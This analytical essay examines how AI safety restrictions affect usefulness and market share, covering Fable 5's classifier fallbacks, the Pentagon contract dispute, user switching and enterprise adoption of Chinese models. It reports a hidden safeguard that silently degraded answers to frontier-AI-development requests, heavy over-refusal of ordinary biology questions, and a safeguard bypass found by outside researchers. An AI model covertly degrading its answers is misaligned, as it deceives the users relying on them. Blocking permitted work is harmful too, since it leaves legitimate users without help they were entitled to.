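Anthropic feared that a model this good at hacking and biology would help criminals and hostile states, so it gave Fable 5 classifiers to check every request. According to Anthropic, at launch they covered hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training a rival on its answers). When a classifier flagged a request, the user saw a notice and got an answer from a fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable.

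The classifiers can't easily tell a vaccine researcher from someone making a weapon, since both may ask how to grow the same pathogen. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with "almost all biology queries blocked" (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026) rather than hold it back for weeks or months while it improved the classifiers. Understanding AI reported that the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback (*Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*).

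Anthropic's launch announcement put the share of affected sessions at less than 5% on average. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at the company, said Fable 5 performed 10 to 20 points better than Opus 4.8, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. If a twentieth of all work went to Opus 4.8, and the gap was 20 points, the average loss would be:

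0.05 × 20 = 1 point

The average customer therefore kept about 95% of the improvement. A biologist whose questions all went to Opus 4.8 lost all 20 points. Averaging also obscures this kind of concentrated loss in voting data on refusals. The share of work affected may also differ from 5%, because a session counts once no matter how many of its requests fell back.

The loss was probably largest in research. In blinded comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus models about 80% of the time. Opus would thus still win about one comparison in five, whereas an ethical refusal in Pasch's data beat an ordinary answer only one time in 25. The judges were very different, but the two figures suggest that users lose much less from a fallback than from a refusal, even in a subject where the weaker model is far behind.

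Software developers who used Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface got this milder treatment only if they set it up. By default they received no answer, only a code giving the reason, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). This may explain the severe effects that independent testers found. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Vals AI met refusals on nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5's score fell from 93% to 56%. Opus 4.8 would probably have answered most of the blocked questions correctly, so a fall that large suggests many got no answer.

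Another safeguard reduced users' privacy. Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models, including business customers' traffic, for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests. It promised not to train models on the data and to log each time a person viewed it. Some testers still withheld their confidential test questions from Fable 5.

### The restriction that users could not see

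The first version of the System Card also described a safeguard that worked in secret. It covered requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialised chips. Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable 5 would speed up rival developers who might not take similar precautions.

Fable 5 answered these requests with no fallback and no notice, but Anthropic made the answers worse by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it worked, or adding a small set of specially trained weights. Willison (2026), a software developer who quoted the passage on his blog, objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies".

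Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. This is a much smaller share than the 5% for the visible safeguards, although one figure counts traffic and the other sessions. But the effect on those few organisations could be large. If they made up exactly 0.1% of customers, accounted for all the affected traffic and used Claude as much as the average customer, the restriction would have weakened:

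0.03% / 0.1% = 30% of their requests

If they used Claude ten times as much as the average, which is plausible for companies that develop AI, the figure would be 3%.

Criticism began within hours. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on openly available models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that safety was an excuse for monopoly. Goldman reports that the critics included safety experts who usually side with Anthropic.

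Others praised the model. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called it a "super exciting release", though he found the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, wrote that it outperformed almost every other public model he had used by a considerable margin. Neither defended the concealment. Anthropic defended the restriction itself, saying it avoided helping those most willing to break its ban on using Claude to build competing models.

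Within about two days Anthropic apologised and said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. In a statement that Willison reproduced, the company explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because it has to withstand users probing it for weaknesses. A hidden one could be targeted more narrowly and released sooner, with very few false positives. Anthropic called its choice of a hidden safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that the visible one might produce more false positives at first.

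Anthropic therefore accepted a larger loss of quality in exchange for honesty. The people who had complained wanted this, but they were not necessarily the ones who would encounter the extra false positives.

Hiding the safeguard also makes developers doubt answers it never affected. Suppose it weakens the answers to 3% of an AI developer's requests, and 10% of the rest get disappointing answers for ordinary reasons. Of every 1,000 requests, 30 get a deliberately weakened answer and 97 get an ordinary bad one. The developer can't tell these apart, so all 127 are suspect, although the safeguard caused fewer than a quarter of them. If a notice marked the 30, the developer could send them elsewhere and would know that the other 97 were ordinary failures.

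Lost usefulness alone is unlikely to explain the anger, because the hidden restriction was small. Blocking almost all biology questions affected far more people, but Anthropic announced that policy, and it reversed only the secret one within days. The comparison is imperfect because the hidden restriction affected AI researchers, who are unusually prominent on social media, and many of them suspected a commercial motive. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research, which would have been just as true of a visible restriction. Anthropic's reputation also made the secrecy matter more. The company had built much of its public identity on putting safety first, according to Fortune (2026), so customers had reason to expect candour.

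### Withdrawal and relaunch

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both versions of the model, barring foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both versions for everyone. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models, including some from other companies, could find the same vulnerabilities.

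The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Coding is one of the main reasons customers buy Fable 5, so this change affected far more of them than the limits on chip design did. Some users soon complained that the model had become worse. In a field note, the software engineer Osmani called Fable 5 the best tool he had for the hard problems it suited, but wrote that "guardrails are real friction today". Anthropic did not say how many coding requests the new classifier flagged. Its figure of less than 5% of sessions dates from the original launch and may understate how often programmers ran into the safeguards in July.

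### The August update and Fable 5.2

On August 7, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier. The company had spent several weeks rewriting the rules that define a risky request, consulting experts, and retraining the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could now get Fable 5's own answers to everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork, and doctors could get more help with clinical tasks.

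Professional researchers gained much less. Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. About 15% of the biology fallbacks at launch remained, and these probably affected mainly the users who most needed the stronger model. The change may have helped virologists very little, even if it removed the loss for students.

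Fable 5.1 followed in September and Fable 5.2 in November. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes safeguards that all three versions share:

| Type of request | What happens |
|---|---|
| Offensive hacking, such as writing malware | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Much biology with both harmless and dangerous uses, such as virology and drug design | Opus 5 answers |
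| Some frontier AI development, such as distributed training | Opus 5 answers |
| Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning | No answer |

Anthropic also warns people who do routine cybersecurity work to expect frequent fallbacks. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web pages, so a document can trigger a fallback even when the user's question is harmless. After a fallback, Opus handles the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Anthropic's figure for affected sessions does not measure how much work moves to Opus, the weaker model.

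Users can turn off automatic switching, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation. Since at least September, Anthropic has charged some customers for requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers block before the model begins to answer. Anthropic says that charging for these requests disrupts coordinated attacks, and that these classifiers have the lowest false positive rates.

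Anthropic is trying to reduce the loss for specialists by checking who they are. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved organisations access to its most capable models for their own research, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. This can remove most of the loss for the people most affected without relaxing the rules for everyone, though small laboratories and independent researchers may find it harder to qualify. Opus 5.5, a cheaper model, now also has biology classifiers similar to Fable's, so users can avoid them only by choosing an older Claude model or a rival's.

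### What customers did

Businesses were slow to adopt Fable 5. The payments company Ramp tracks what American companies spend on AI. About a month after the relaunch, its *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reported that Fable 5 made up 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on its models. (Tokens are the short pieces of text by which AI companies bill.) OpenAI's best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made up 25% of the tokens businesses bought from OpenAI and 23% of the spending.

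Ramp blames the price. Its own figures support this if they are turned into a price per token, relative to each company's other models:

Fable 5: (11.4 / 6) / (88.6 / 94) ≈ 2.0

GPT-5.6 Sol: (23 / 25) / (77 / 75) ≈ 0.9

Businesses paid about twice as much per token for Fable 5 as for Anthropic's other models, while OpenAI charged no premium for its best model. Subscribers also had to pay extra for Fable 5 from July 8, a week after it returned. In *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026), analysts and investors also attributed the model's difficulty attracting users to its price, and said older models could handle most business tasks.

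The safeguards may have contributed too. Opus 5, which Anthropic released in late July, overtook Fable 5 in business spending within a month. It was cheaper and had no biology fallback, answering biology questions under rules similar to those for Opus 4.8. Its success could be due to the lower price, the lighter restrictions or both.

Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, did tell Hammond that one safeguard, the data retention rules, had held back adoption, but he gave no estimate of the effect. Hammond attributes these rules to the Trump administration, but Anthropic announced them at launch, three days before the export controls. Law firms, banks and hospitals would plausibly mind a 30-day record of their requests more than an occasional fallback.

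Anthropic as a whole kept growing. In July, 43.5% of American businesses paid for its products, up 1.1 percentage points from June, and Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* put the figure at 43.8% for August. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. This growth doesn't show that customers accepted Fable 5's restrictions, because Claude was already gaining customers early in 2026 and anyone who disliked the restrictions could switch to Opus without leaving Anthropic. Hammond reports that revenue growth slowed in June, mostly because of the government's action, and then recovered. That slowdown measures the effect of losing the model altogether.

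No published figure on usage, revenue or switching isolates the effect of the safeguards. The complaints show that people were annoyed, but not how many left. Osmani complained about the safeguards but still praised the model.

The August update comes closest to a natural experiment, because biology fallbacks fell sharply while the model's base price stayed the same. If the fallbacks had been keeping many businesses away, Fable 5's share of spending should have risen, but more than two weeks later Hammond reported that it had levelled off at about 11%. This is only weak evidence that the biology safeguard lost Anthropic few business customers, because two weeks is a short time, Opus 5 was drawing customers away, and Ramp's data on individual models come from a sample that leans towards technology companies, which probably include few biologists. A better test would compare the change in spending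 on Fable 5 by drug and healthcare companies after the update with the change at other companies over the same weeks.

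## The move from ChatGPT to Claude after the Pentagon contract

In February 2026, Anthropic lost a military contract over two rules that made no difference to ordinary users. Consumers responded by downloading Claude in record numbers, and some deleted ChatGPT. This shows how much a company's safety stance can matter to people who give up little or nothing to support it. By contrast, Fable 5's safeguards a few months later made the model less useful to some paying users.

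### The refusal and the contract

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that choose and attack targets without a human. The department demanded the right to "any lawful use". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on February 26, 2026, and wrote that, to the company's knowledge, the two exceptions had not slowed the armed forces' use of its models (*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, 2026).

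The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label that usually applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists the same two limits as Anthropic's, plus one on high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract allowed "all lawful purposes", and OpenAI added explicit wording against domestic surveillance only on March 2, after the backlash had begun. Altman said that day that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*. Few consumers are likely to have compared the two companies' terms,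 and most were probably reacting to one company giving up a contract and another taking it.

Neither company's terms changed how its chatbot answered the public, so Anthropic's two rules did not reduce quality for consumers. The Pentagon was the one customer the rules restricted, and it left. By mid-June it said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, Fortune (2026) reported. If Amodei was right that the rules had not got in the Pentagon's way, it left either because it would not let a supplier set limits or for political reasons. In August a federal court ruled that the supply-chain designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).

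### The first weekend

Sensor Tower, which estimates how many people download and use apps, published figures for the following days. The table shows the day-to-day changes in the United States, as reported in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026).

| | Friday, Feb 27 | Saturday, Feb 28 | Sunday, Mar 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT uninstalls | | +295% | |
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% |
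| ChatGPT daily users | | −13% | −5% |
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% |

An increase of 295% means that about four times as many people deleted ChatGPT on Saturday as on Friday. Lee adds that the number of uninstalls had changed by an average of 9% from one day to the next over the previous month. Some reports misstated these figures. Cyber Daily's *ChatGPT uninstalls skyrocket 295% following DOD deal* (2026) gives 9% as the usual "uninstall rate" and 295% as the new one, as if 9% of users normally deleted the app each day. A rate of 295% would then be impossible, because an app can't lose more than 100% of its users.

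Lee doesn't say how many people deleted ChatGPT, but the percentages allow a rough estimate. From Saturday to Tuesday, daily uninstalls averaged three times their level over the previous 30 days. The extra deletions over those four days equalled eight ordinary days' worth (4 × 2). If one user in 1,000 deletes the app on an ordinary day (an invented figure), ChatGPT had lost an extra 0.8% of its American app users by Tuesday because of the backlash. Some may have kept their accounts and used the website.

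Claude's downloads doubled in two days, rising 37% and then 51%. It became the most downloaded iPhone app in the country on Saturday, and on Monday it passed ChatGPT in downloads across all phones for the first time. ChatGPT's downloads fell 13% on Saturday, but they had risen 14% the day before, so Saturday's figure was almost the same as Thursday's. The drop in ChatGPT's daily users was probably mostly a weekend lull, since Lee puts its American daily users only 2% below the previous week.

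Claude's percentage gains look large partly because ChatGPT's mobile audience was sixty times as big. On Monday, Claude's daily users worldwide rose by 10% and ChatGPT's by 3%, so ChatGPT added about eighteen times as many people (60 × 3% against 10%), though many of them were probably returning after the weekend. The strongest sign of commitment is that Claude's revenue from in-app subscriptions rose by 28% on Friday and another 25% on Saturday.

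### The boycott's numbers

The QuitGPT campaign was urging people to leave ChatGPT before the Pentagon deal. It began after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a group supporting Trump, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. The campaign claimed over 700,000 supporters before the deal, Futurism reported. It claimed 1.5 million by March 2, according to Farrant (2026), in *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, and 2.5 million within about a week of the deal.

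These totals include people who cancelled a subscription, promised to stop using ChatGPT or only shared a post about the boycott. TechRadar reported, also in February, that 17,000 people had signed pledges on the campaign's website. If that figure is comparable with the 700,000, only about one supporter in forty had signed. By June the campaign claimed four million and told visitors that the figure came from signatures, social media shares and "credible app usage data", according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*.

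ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in March, according to FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026). The 2.5 million were therefore 0.28% of its users, and four million would be 0.44%. In *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, Alberto (2026) considers a harsher case in which ten million people leave, 5% of whom had been paying. OpenAI would lose about $10 million a month, which over a year is 0.4% of its $30 billion revenue target. The 5% may be too low, since people who join a campaign to cancel subscriptions are probably more likely than average to have one. Even if a quarter of the ten million had been paying, the loss would be about 2% of the target.

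ChatGPT had already lost far more market share without a boycott. Its share of American mobile app use fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026, according to estimates by the tracking company Apptopia reported in *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026). Over the same year, Gemini gained 10.5 points and Elon Musk's Grok gained 13.6, together about equal to ChatGPT's loss of 23.8. QuitGPT strongly advises people not to use Grok, so users probably didn't leave ChatGPT in 2025 to find a company with stricter principles.

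### What remained by summer

Claude kept most of its gains. Similarweb's traffic estimates show 203 million visits to Claude's website in January and 824 million in April (Rijo, 2026, *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*). Monthly visits then stayed between 947 million and 969 million from May to August. Growth continued on phones, where Claude had 157 million monthly users in August, 17 times as many as a year earlier.

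Claude's share of visits to AI chatbot websites rose from 2.2% to 6.02% in one month that spring, according to Similarweb data in The Decoder's *ChatGPT bleeds market share as Claude posts explosive monthly growth*. Gemini gained far more over the year, rising from 6% to 25.46% while ChatGPT fell from 77.43% to 56.72%. The Decoder attributes Gemini's rise mainly to Google's promotion of it on Android phones, so that promotion seems to have won more users than a reputation for principle. By late May ChatGPT's share was down to 52.7%, according to PPC Land (2026).

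Paying customers also stayed after sign-ups spiked in March, and their number kept growing. *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the data company Indagari analysed card payments by about 28 million American consumers and found that the number paying for Claude rose by roughly 75% between January and mid-May.

Another tracker, AppMagic, estimated that people spent $7.5 million in Claude's mobile app in January and $97.2 million in July, according to 凤凰网's *Claude移动端7月收入9720万美元，同比增幅近1200%* (2026), a Chinese news report. ChatGPT's mobile revenue grew by 28% over the same months, to $312.2 million. Claude's monthly mobile revenue rose by about $90 million and ChatGPT's by about $68 million. ChatGPT's business did not shrink as Claude's grew, and it passed a billion monthly users in May. Many people presumably pay for or use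 both.

If the dispute caused only a tenth of the increase in Claude's mobile revenue, it brought in $9 million a month, enough to make up for the lost $200 million contract in about 22 months, before app store fees. This comparison somewhat understates Anthropic's loss, because the government's order covered every federal agency, not just the Pentagon.

It is harder to tell whether the people who left ChatGPT in protest stayed away. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* uses emailed receipts to track Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of December. Six months later, 80.4% of those who paid only for ChatGPT at the start still subscribed to it, versus 72.5% of those who also paid for Claude. Of the 2,439 people who started with both, 24.7% kept only Claude and 5.0% kept only ChatGPT.

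People who knew both products and dropped one dropped ChatGPT five times as often as Claude. But they were already paying for Claude before the dispute and made up less than 6% of the ChatGPT subscribers in the sample. Without figures for an ordinary six months, it is impossible to tell from the 80.4% whether the boycott raised cancellations among the other subscribers.

It is also unclear how long the newcomers stayed with Claude. In June, ChatGPT still kept more of its new sign-ups than Claude did, though the gap was closing. Rijo reports that the share of new users of Claude's website who were still active after six months rose from 25% to 45%. But Similarweb's data end in August, so that figure can cover only people who joined by February, which excludes nearly everyone who arrived during the March spike.

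### Other reasons to switch

Claude was climbing Apple's American App Store rankings before the dispute. Lee reports that it rose from 124th on January 28 to the twenties by February 22, four days before Amodei's refusal. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, points to Anthropic's Super Bowl ads, which mocked OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT. Claude ranked 42nd before they appeared. Alberto says Claude tripled its share of American daily users in February and credits the dispute, but the dispute became public only in the last days of the month.

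Anthropic had also just released new models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and a feature that let people import what another chatbot had stored about them. The import feature removed one of the main obstacles to leaving, because a new assistant otherwise has no information about its user. Some subscribers may have wanted to switch for months and done so when it became easy.

Politics and trust are hard to separate here. Trump called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company", and people explaining on social media why they were leaving ChatGPT cited Brockman's donation as well as the contract, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*. For some of them, choosing Claude was a way to oppose the president. A similar dispute under a president they supported might have had no effect on them or led them to favor ChatGPT.

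The dispute also gave Claude a lot of publicity in a country where many people had never tried it. Many people stay with their usual product because they don't think about switching, and a week of headlines made them think about it. Gemini downloads are a rough check, since Google had no part in the dispute. They rose by 9%, against a usual daily change of 2%, so part of the shift was away from OpenAI or towards AI apps in general. Claude's much larger rise must have come from something specific to Claude, but that could be admiration, curiosity or both.

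### A choice between near-equals

Switching to Claude was free, and users lost little quality. In February, Tom's Guide judged in *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* (2026) that moving to a rival involved trade-offs but "no longer means giving up capability". In a March survey by Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude valued their tools similarly.

In the logit model, apart from random variation, a user prefers the more trusted product whenever its quality penalty is below their tolerance. When the penalty is close to zero, even a slight preference for the trusted company is enough. The people who moved to Claude would have made the same choice whether they were willing to lose one point of accuracy or thirty. The weekend's downloads therefore show that some people's tolerance was above zero, but not how far above.

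Besides Claude and Gemini, the QuitGPT campaign recommended Confer, Alpine and Proton's Lumo as more private or open-source alternatives. Switching to Lumo, at least, would have meant a larger loss of quality. Sensor Tower's account of the weekend describes surges for Claude and a small one for Gemini but mentions none of the other three, though Lumo's absence is partly due to its lack of publicity. Even people angry enough to delete an app over a company's ethics, who had a list of private alternatives, visibly moved in large numbers only to Claude, which meant almost no loss of quality.

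## What a quality penalty does to market share

The logit model, with numbers from Zou's choice experiment, can give a rough estimate of how many users a noticeably weaker product would keep. The move from ChatGPT to Claude could not show this.

### An even contest

Suppose two AI assistants are equally good and cost the same, but one promises that no employee will read users' conversations. In Zou's experiment, a price difference of one dollar a month moved choices by about one percentage point. When two products are evenly matched, a small change in the value of one changes its share by a quarter as much. The weight of a dollar is therefore about:

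0.01 / 0.25 = 0.04

Respondents valued the promise at $11.20 a month, which is 0.04 × 11.20 ≈ 0.45 on the model's scale. The more private assistant would then win exp(0.45) / (exp(0.45) + 1), or about 61% of users, and its rival 39%. If the privacy rule also makes the assistant less useful, by an amount that users value at d dollars a month, its share is:

1 / (1 + exp(−0.04 × (11.20 − d)))

A penalty worth $11.20 restores the even split.

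The formula assumes that everyone compares the two products, but in the Bing experiment about a third of users never reconsidered their search engine. If we assume the same of AI assistant users, and that those who never reconsider are split evenly between the two products, the private assistant's share without a penalty is 1/3 × 50 + 2/3 × 61, or about 57%. The table shows how the result changes across the range of estimates from the Bing experiment.

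| Monthly value of the quality penalty | Everyone reconsiders | 20% never do | 34% never do | 41% never do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 59% | 57% | 56% |
| $11.20 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| $20 | 41% | 43% | 44% | 45% |
| $40 | 24% | 29% | 33% | 35% |

User inattention lowers the private assistant's market share by a few points when it is the better choice, and raises it by up to 11 points when it is much worse. AI users may be more attentive than search engine users, since 43% of Zou's respondents deliberately used different assistants for different kinds of task. But an assistant that remembers past conversations is harder to leave than a search engine.

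Few products with strict rules start with half the market. An assistant with a 10% share has odds of 1 to 9, and the promise multiplies those odds by exp(0.45), or about 1.57. Its share rises to 14.8% if everyone reconsiders their choice, or to 13.2% if a third of users never do. Even the smaller gain is about a third more customers.

If people react twice as strongly to prices they actually have to pay, the promise is worth only $5.60. The private assistant still gets a 61% share when there is no quality penalty, because that share depends on the weight people give the promise, not its dollar value. But a penalty worth $5.60 is enough to cancel its advantage.

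### When only a few users care

Zou's most concerned respondents valued avoiding human review at more than $15 a month and avoiding training at almost $7, compared with $2.97 overall.

In a more extreme, invented example, 20% of users value a promise at $40 a month and the other 80% value it at $4. The average is still $11.20 (0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 4). The next table gives the constrained product's share against one rival when all users reconsider which product to use. The last column multiplies all the weights by five, which makes chance matter much less. It may be closer to real purchases, because at the original price weight of 0.04, a person would turn down an identical plan that was $25 cheaper 27% of the time.

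| Monthly value of the quality penalty | Share among the 20% | Share among the 80% | Total | Total if chance matters less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 54% | 60% | 75% |
| $5 | 80% | 49% | 55% | 56% |
| $10 | 77% | 44% | 51% | 38% |
| $20 | 69% | 35% | 41% | 23% |
| $40 | 50% | 19% | 25% | 10% |

When chance matters less, the constrained product leads only while the penalty is below about $6.50, not much more than the $4 that most users would tolerate. The average of $11.20 is then misleading, because if every user valued the promise at that amount, the product would have 56% of the market at a $10 penalty instead of 38%.

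At a penalty of $20, the product keeps almost all of the devoted minority, who then make up 86% of its customers, and loses nearly everyone else. Its share then changes little until the penalty approaches $40, when the minority starts to leave too. A company with a $20 penalty has little reason to loosen its rules slightly, because a small improvement in usefulness would win over few of the other 80%. To win many of them, it would have to cut the penalty to a few dollars.

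An AI assistant with a small market share can earn more revenue than a more widely used one. Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues analysed app data for seven AI assistants in *Three Strategic Bets on AI’s Future*. In December 2025 Claude had about 0.5% of daily mobile users and Gemini had 12.5%, yet Claude earned over 40 times as much per user and 61% more mobile revenue in total. Part of the difference is because Claude's users are concentrated in rich countries.

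In Zou's survey, Claude was the main assistant for 33% of coding tasks, compared with 7% of users overall, so it probably held its niche largely because it wrote code well. That niche is therefore not evidence that people gave up capability for Claude's safeguards.

Market share can also make a company look worse off than it is when the market is growing quickly. ChatGPT's share of daily mobile users fell from 89% to 79% between 2023 and 2025, while the number of those users more than tripled. A company with strict rules can similarly lose share and still gain customers, at least until growth slows.

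### Where the risky prompts go

A company doesn't necessarily lose a customer when its model refuses a prompt, since the customer can take just that prompt elsewhere. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) studied how this affects competition, using votes from Chatbot Arena to model whether users send risky prompts and which model they then prefer, given that it might refuse.

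Proprietary models gave better answers and had larger market shares than open models, which anyone can download, but they also refused more often. These refusals let weaker open models compete for risky prompts, which made the market less concentrated. Kireyev and Vitorino conclude that requiring every model to follow the same moderation rules could increase concentration in favour of the proprietary models. Only the abstract is public, and it gives no estimates of the size of these effects.

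As an invented example, suppose a strict model beats an open rival on 80% of ordinary prompts because it is better, but on only 30% of risky ones because it refuses many of them. If a tenth of prompts are risky, its overall share is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 30 = 75%. If the rival had to refuse the same prompts, the strict model would win 80% of both kinds, raising its overall share by five points.

The same mechanism weakens the protection a refusal provides, because some people who are refused get their answer from a less careful rival. They may also see how the rival handles ordinary requests. Chatbot Arena visitors get a second model's answer without having to look for one, so it is uncertain how often this happens elsewhere.

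### Companies that buy Chinese models

Business buyers are a useful test of the reasoning so far, because many of them compare models carefully and employ security staff. Many American companies now use Chinese open-weight models, which they can download, adapt and run on their own servers.

In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported on this trend. Companies adopt these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American ones. The committees compared the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which American phone carriers kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove such equipment.

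Airbnb uses a customised version of Alibaba's Qwen to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The food delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This became public only when an outside developer recognised the Moonshot model.

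Lindy, an American start-up with 25 employees, was paying more for AI than for salaries until it replaced Claude with DeepSeek in June. 凤凰网's *美国企业开源AI支出89%流向中国模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the switch cut its AI costs by about 95%. DeepSeek completed as many requests successfully but was slightly slower. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made two Chinese models the default for its engineers and nearly halved its AI spending.

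Measured in money, the shift looks small. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report by a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, draws on a September survey of nearly 400 people who make decisions about AI at American companies. According to 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, open models processed 19% of these companies' tokens, up from 11% a year earlier, but their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. Chinese models received 89% of that spending. Open models cost $0.13 per million tokens on average and closed ones $0.70, which explains the gap:

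(19 × 0.13) / (19 × 0.13 + 81 × 0.70) ≈ 4%

Even the 19% may be too low, because a company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers may not count those tokens as purchases. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing.

The shift was much larger on OpenRouter, a service that connects software developers to many models. Open-weight models went from 31% of tokens in December 2025 to 78% in late November 2026, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026). Closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending. OpenRouter's customers are probably unusually willing to switch, since the service is meant to make switching easy.

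Staying with a supplier whose models cost $0.57 more per million tokens is cheap for a company that uses AI a little and expensive for one that uses it a lot. Suppose a company would pay an extra $1,000 a month for a supplier it trusts. That covers the price difference on about 1.75 billion tokens. OpenRouter's average request from a person carries about 3,500 tokens and the average request from an AI agent about 86,200, so the company could make roughly 500,000 requests from people but only 20,000 from agents. As companies hand more work to agents, a fixed monthly premium for trust covers a smaller share of their use.

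These companies may have taken security into account. Airbnb runs Qwen on servers in the United States, which the committees agree greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. The model could still behave in ways its users can't detect. Fortune (2026) reported that companies also choose open-weight models to be more confident that nobody will use their data to train a competing product. A company that cares about privacy could therefore prefer a Chinese model on its own servers to an American one whose maker keeps its requests for 30 days.

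Other evidence suggests that many businesses still pay for suppliers they trust. In a 2024 Menlo survey (quoted in Willison, 2024), 46% of organisations that changed models gave security and safety as a reason, slightly more than the 44% who named price. More than a third of companies in a survey by a16z, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, preferred proprietary models, and the preference was growing, according to The Decoder. 许, in *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI*, reports that Claude and ChatGPT were the most used models in July 2026 on LaunchLemonade, a platform for building AI agents in regulated industries, although the Chinese model GLM 5.2 had reached the top five.

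In the 2026 Menlo survey, Anthropic received 55% of what companies spent on model APIs. The most trusted suppliers also sell the most capable models, so we can't tell from this spending how much companies pay for data protection or security audits and how much for performance. The reasons people give in surveys may not match how they actually choose, and few managers would tell a researcher that security didn't matter to them.

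Many companies avoid the choice by dividing the work among models. Quartz (2026) reported that DoorDash gave lower-level tasks to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, and that the company's AI research lab rated both that model and Claude Fable 5 better and cheaper than the Anthropic models it had used before. A supplier with strict rules can keep the hard or sensitive tasks but lose the routine ones, which use many tokens and are easy to move.

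### When a constrained product can compete

A company whose model is well ahead of its rivals' can accept a quality penalty and remain competitive. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, used votes from Chatbot Arena to estimate how much more people valued the models available in July 2025 than those of a year earlier. He converted the result to dollars using a survey figure that put the average American user's benefit from AI at $98 a month. The gain was $37 to $53 a month, depending on whether people pick the best model for every prompt or stick with one company.

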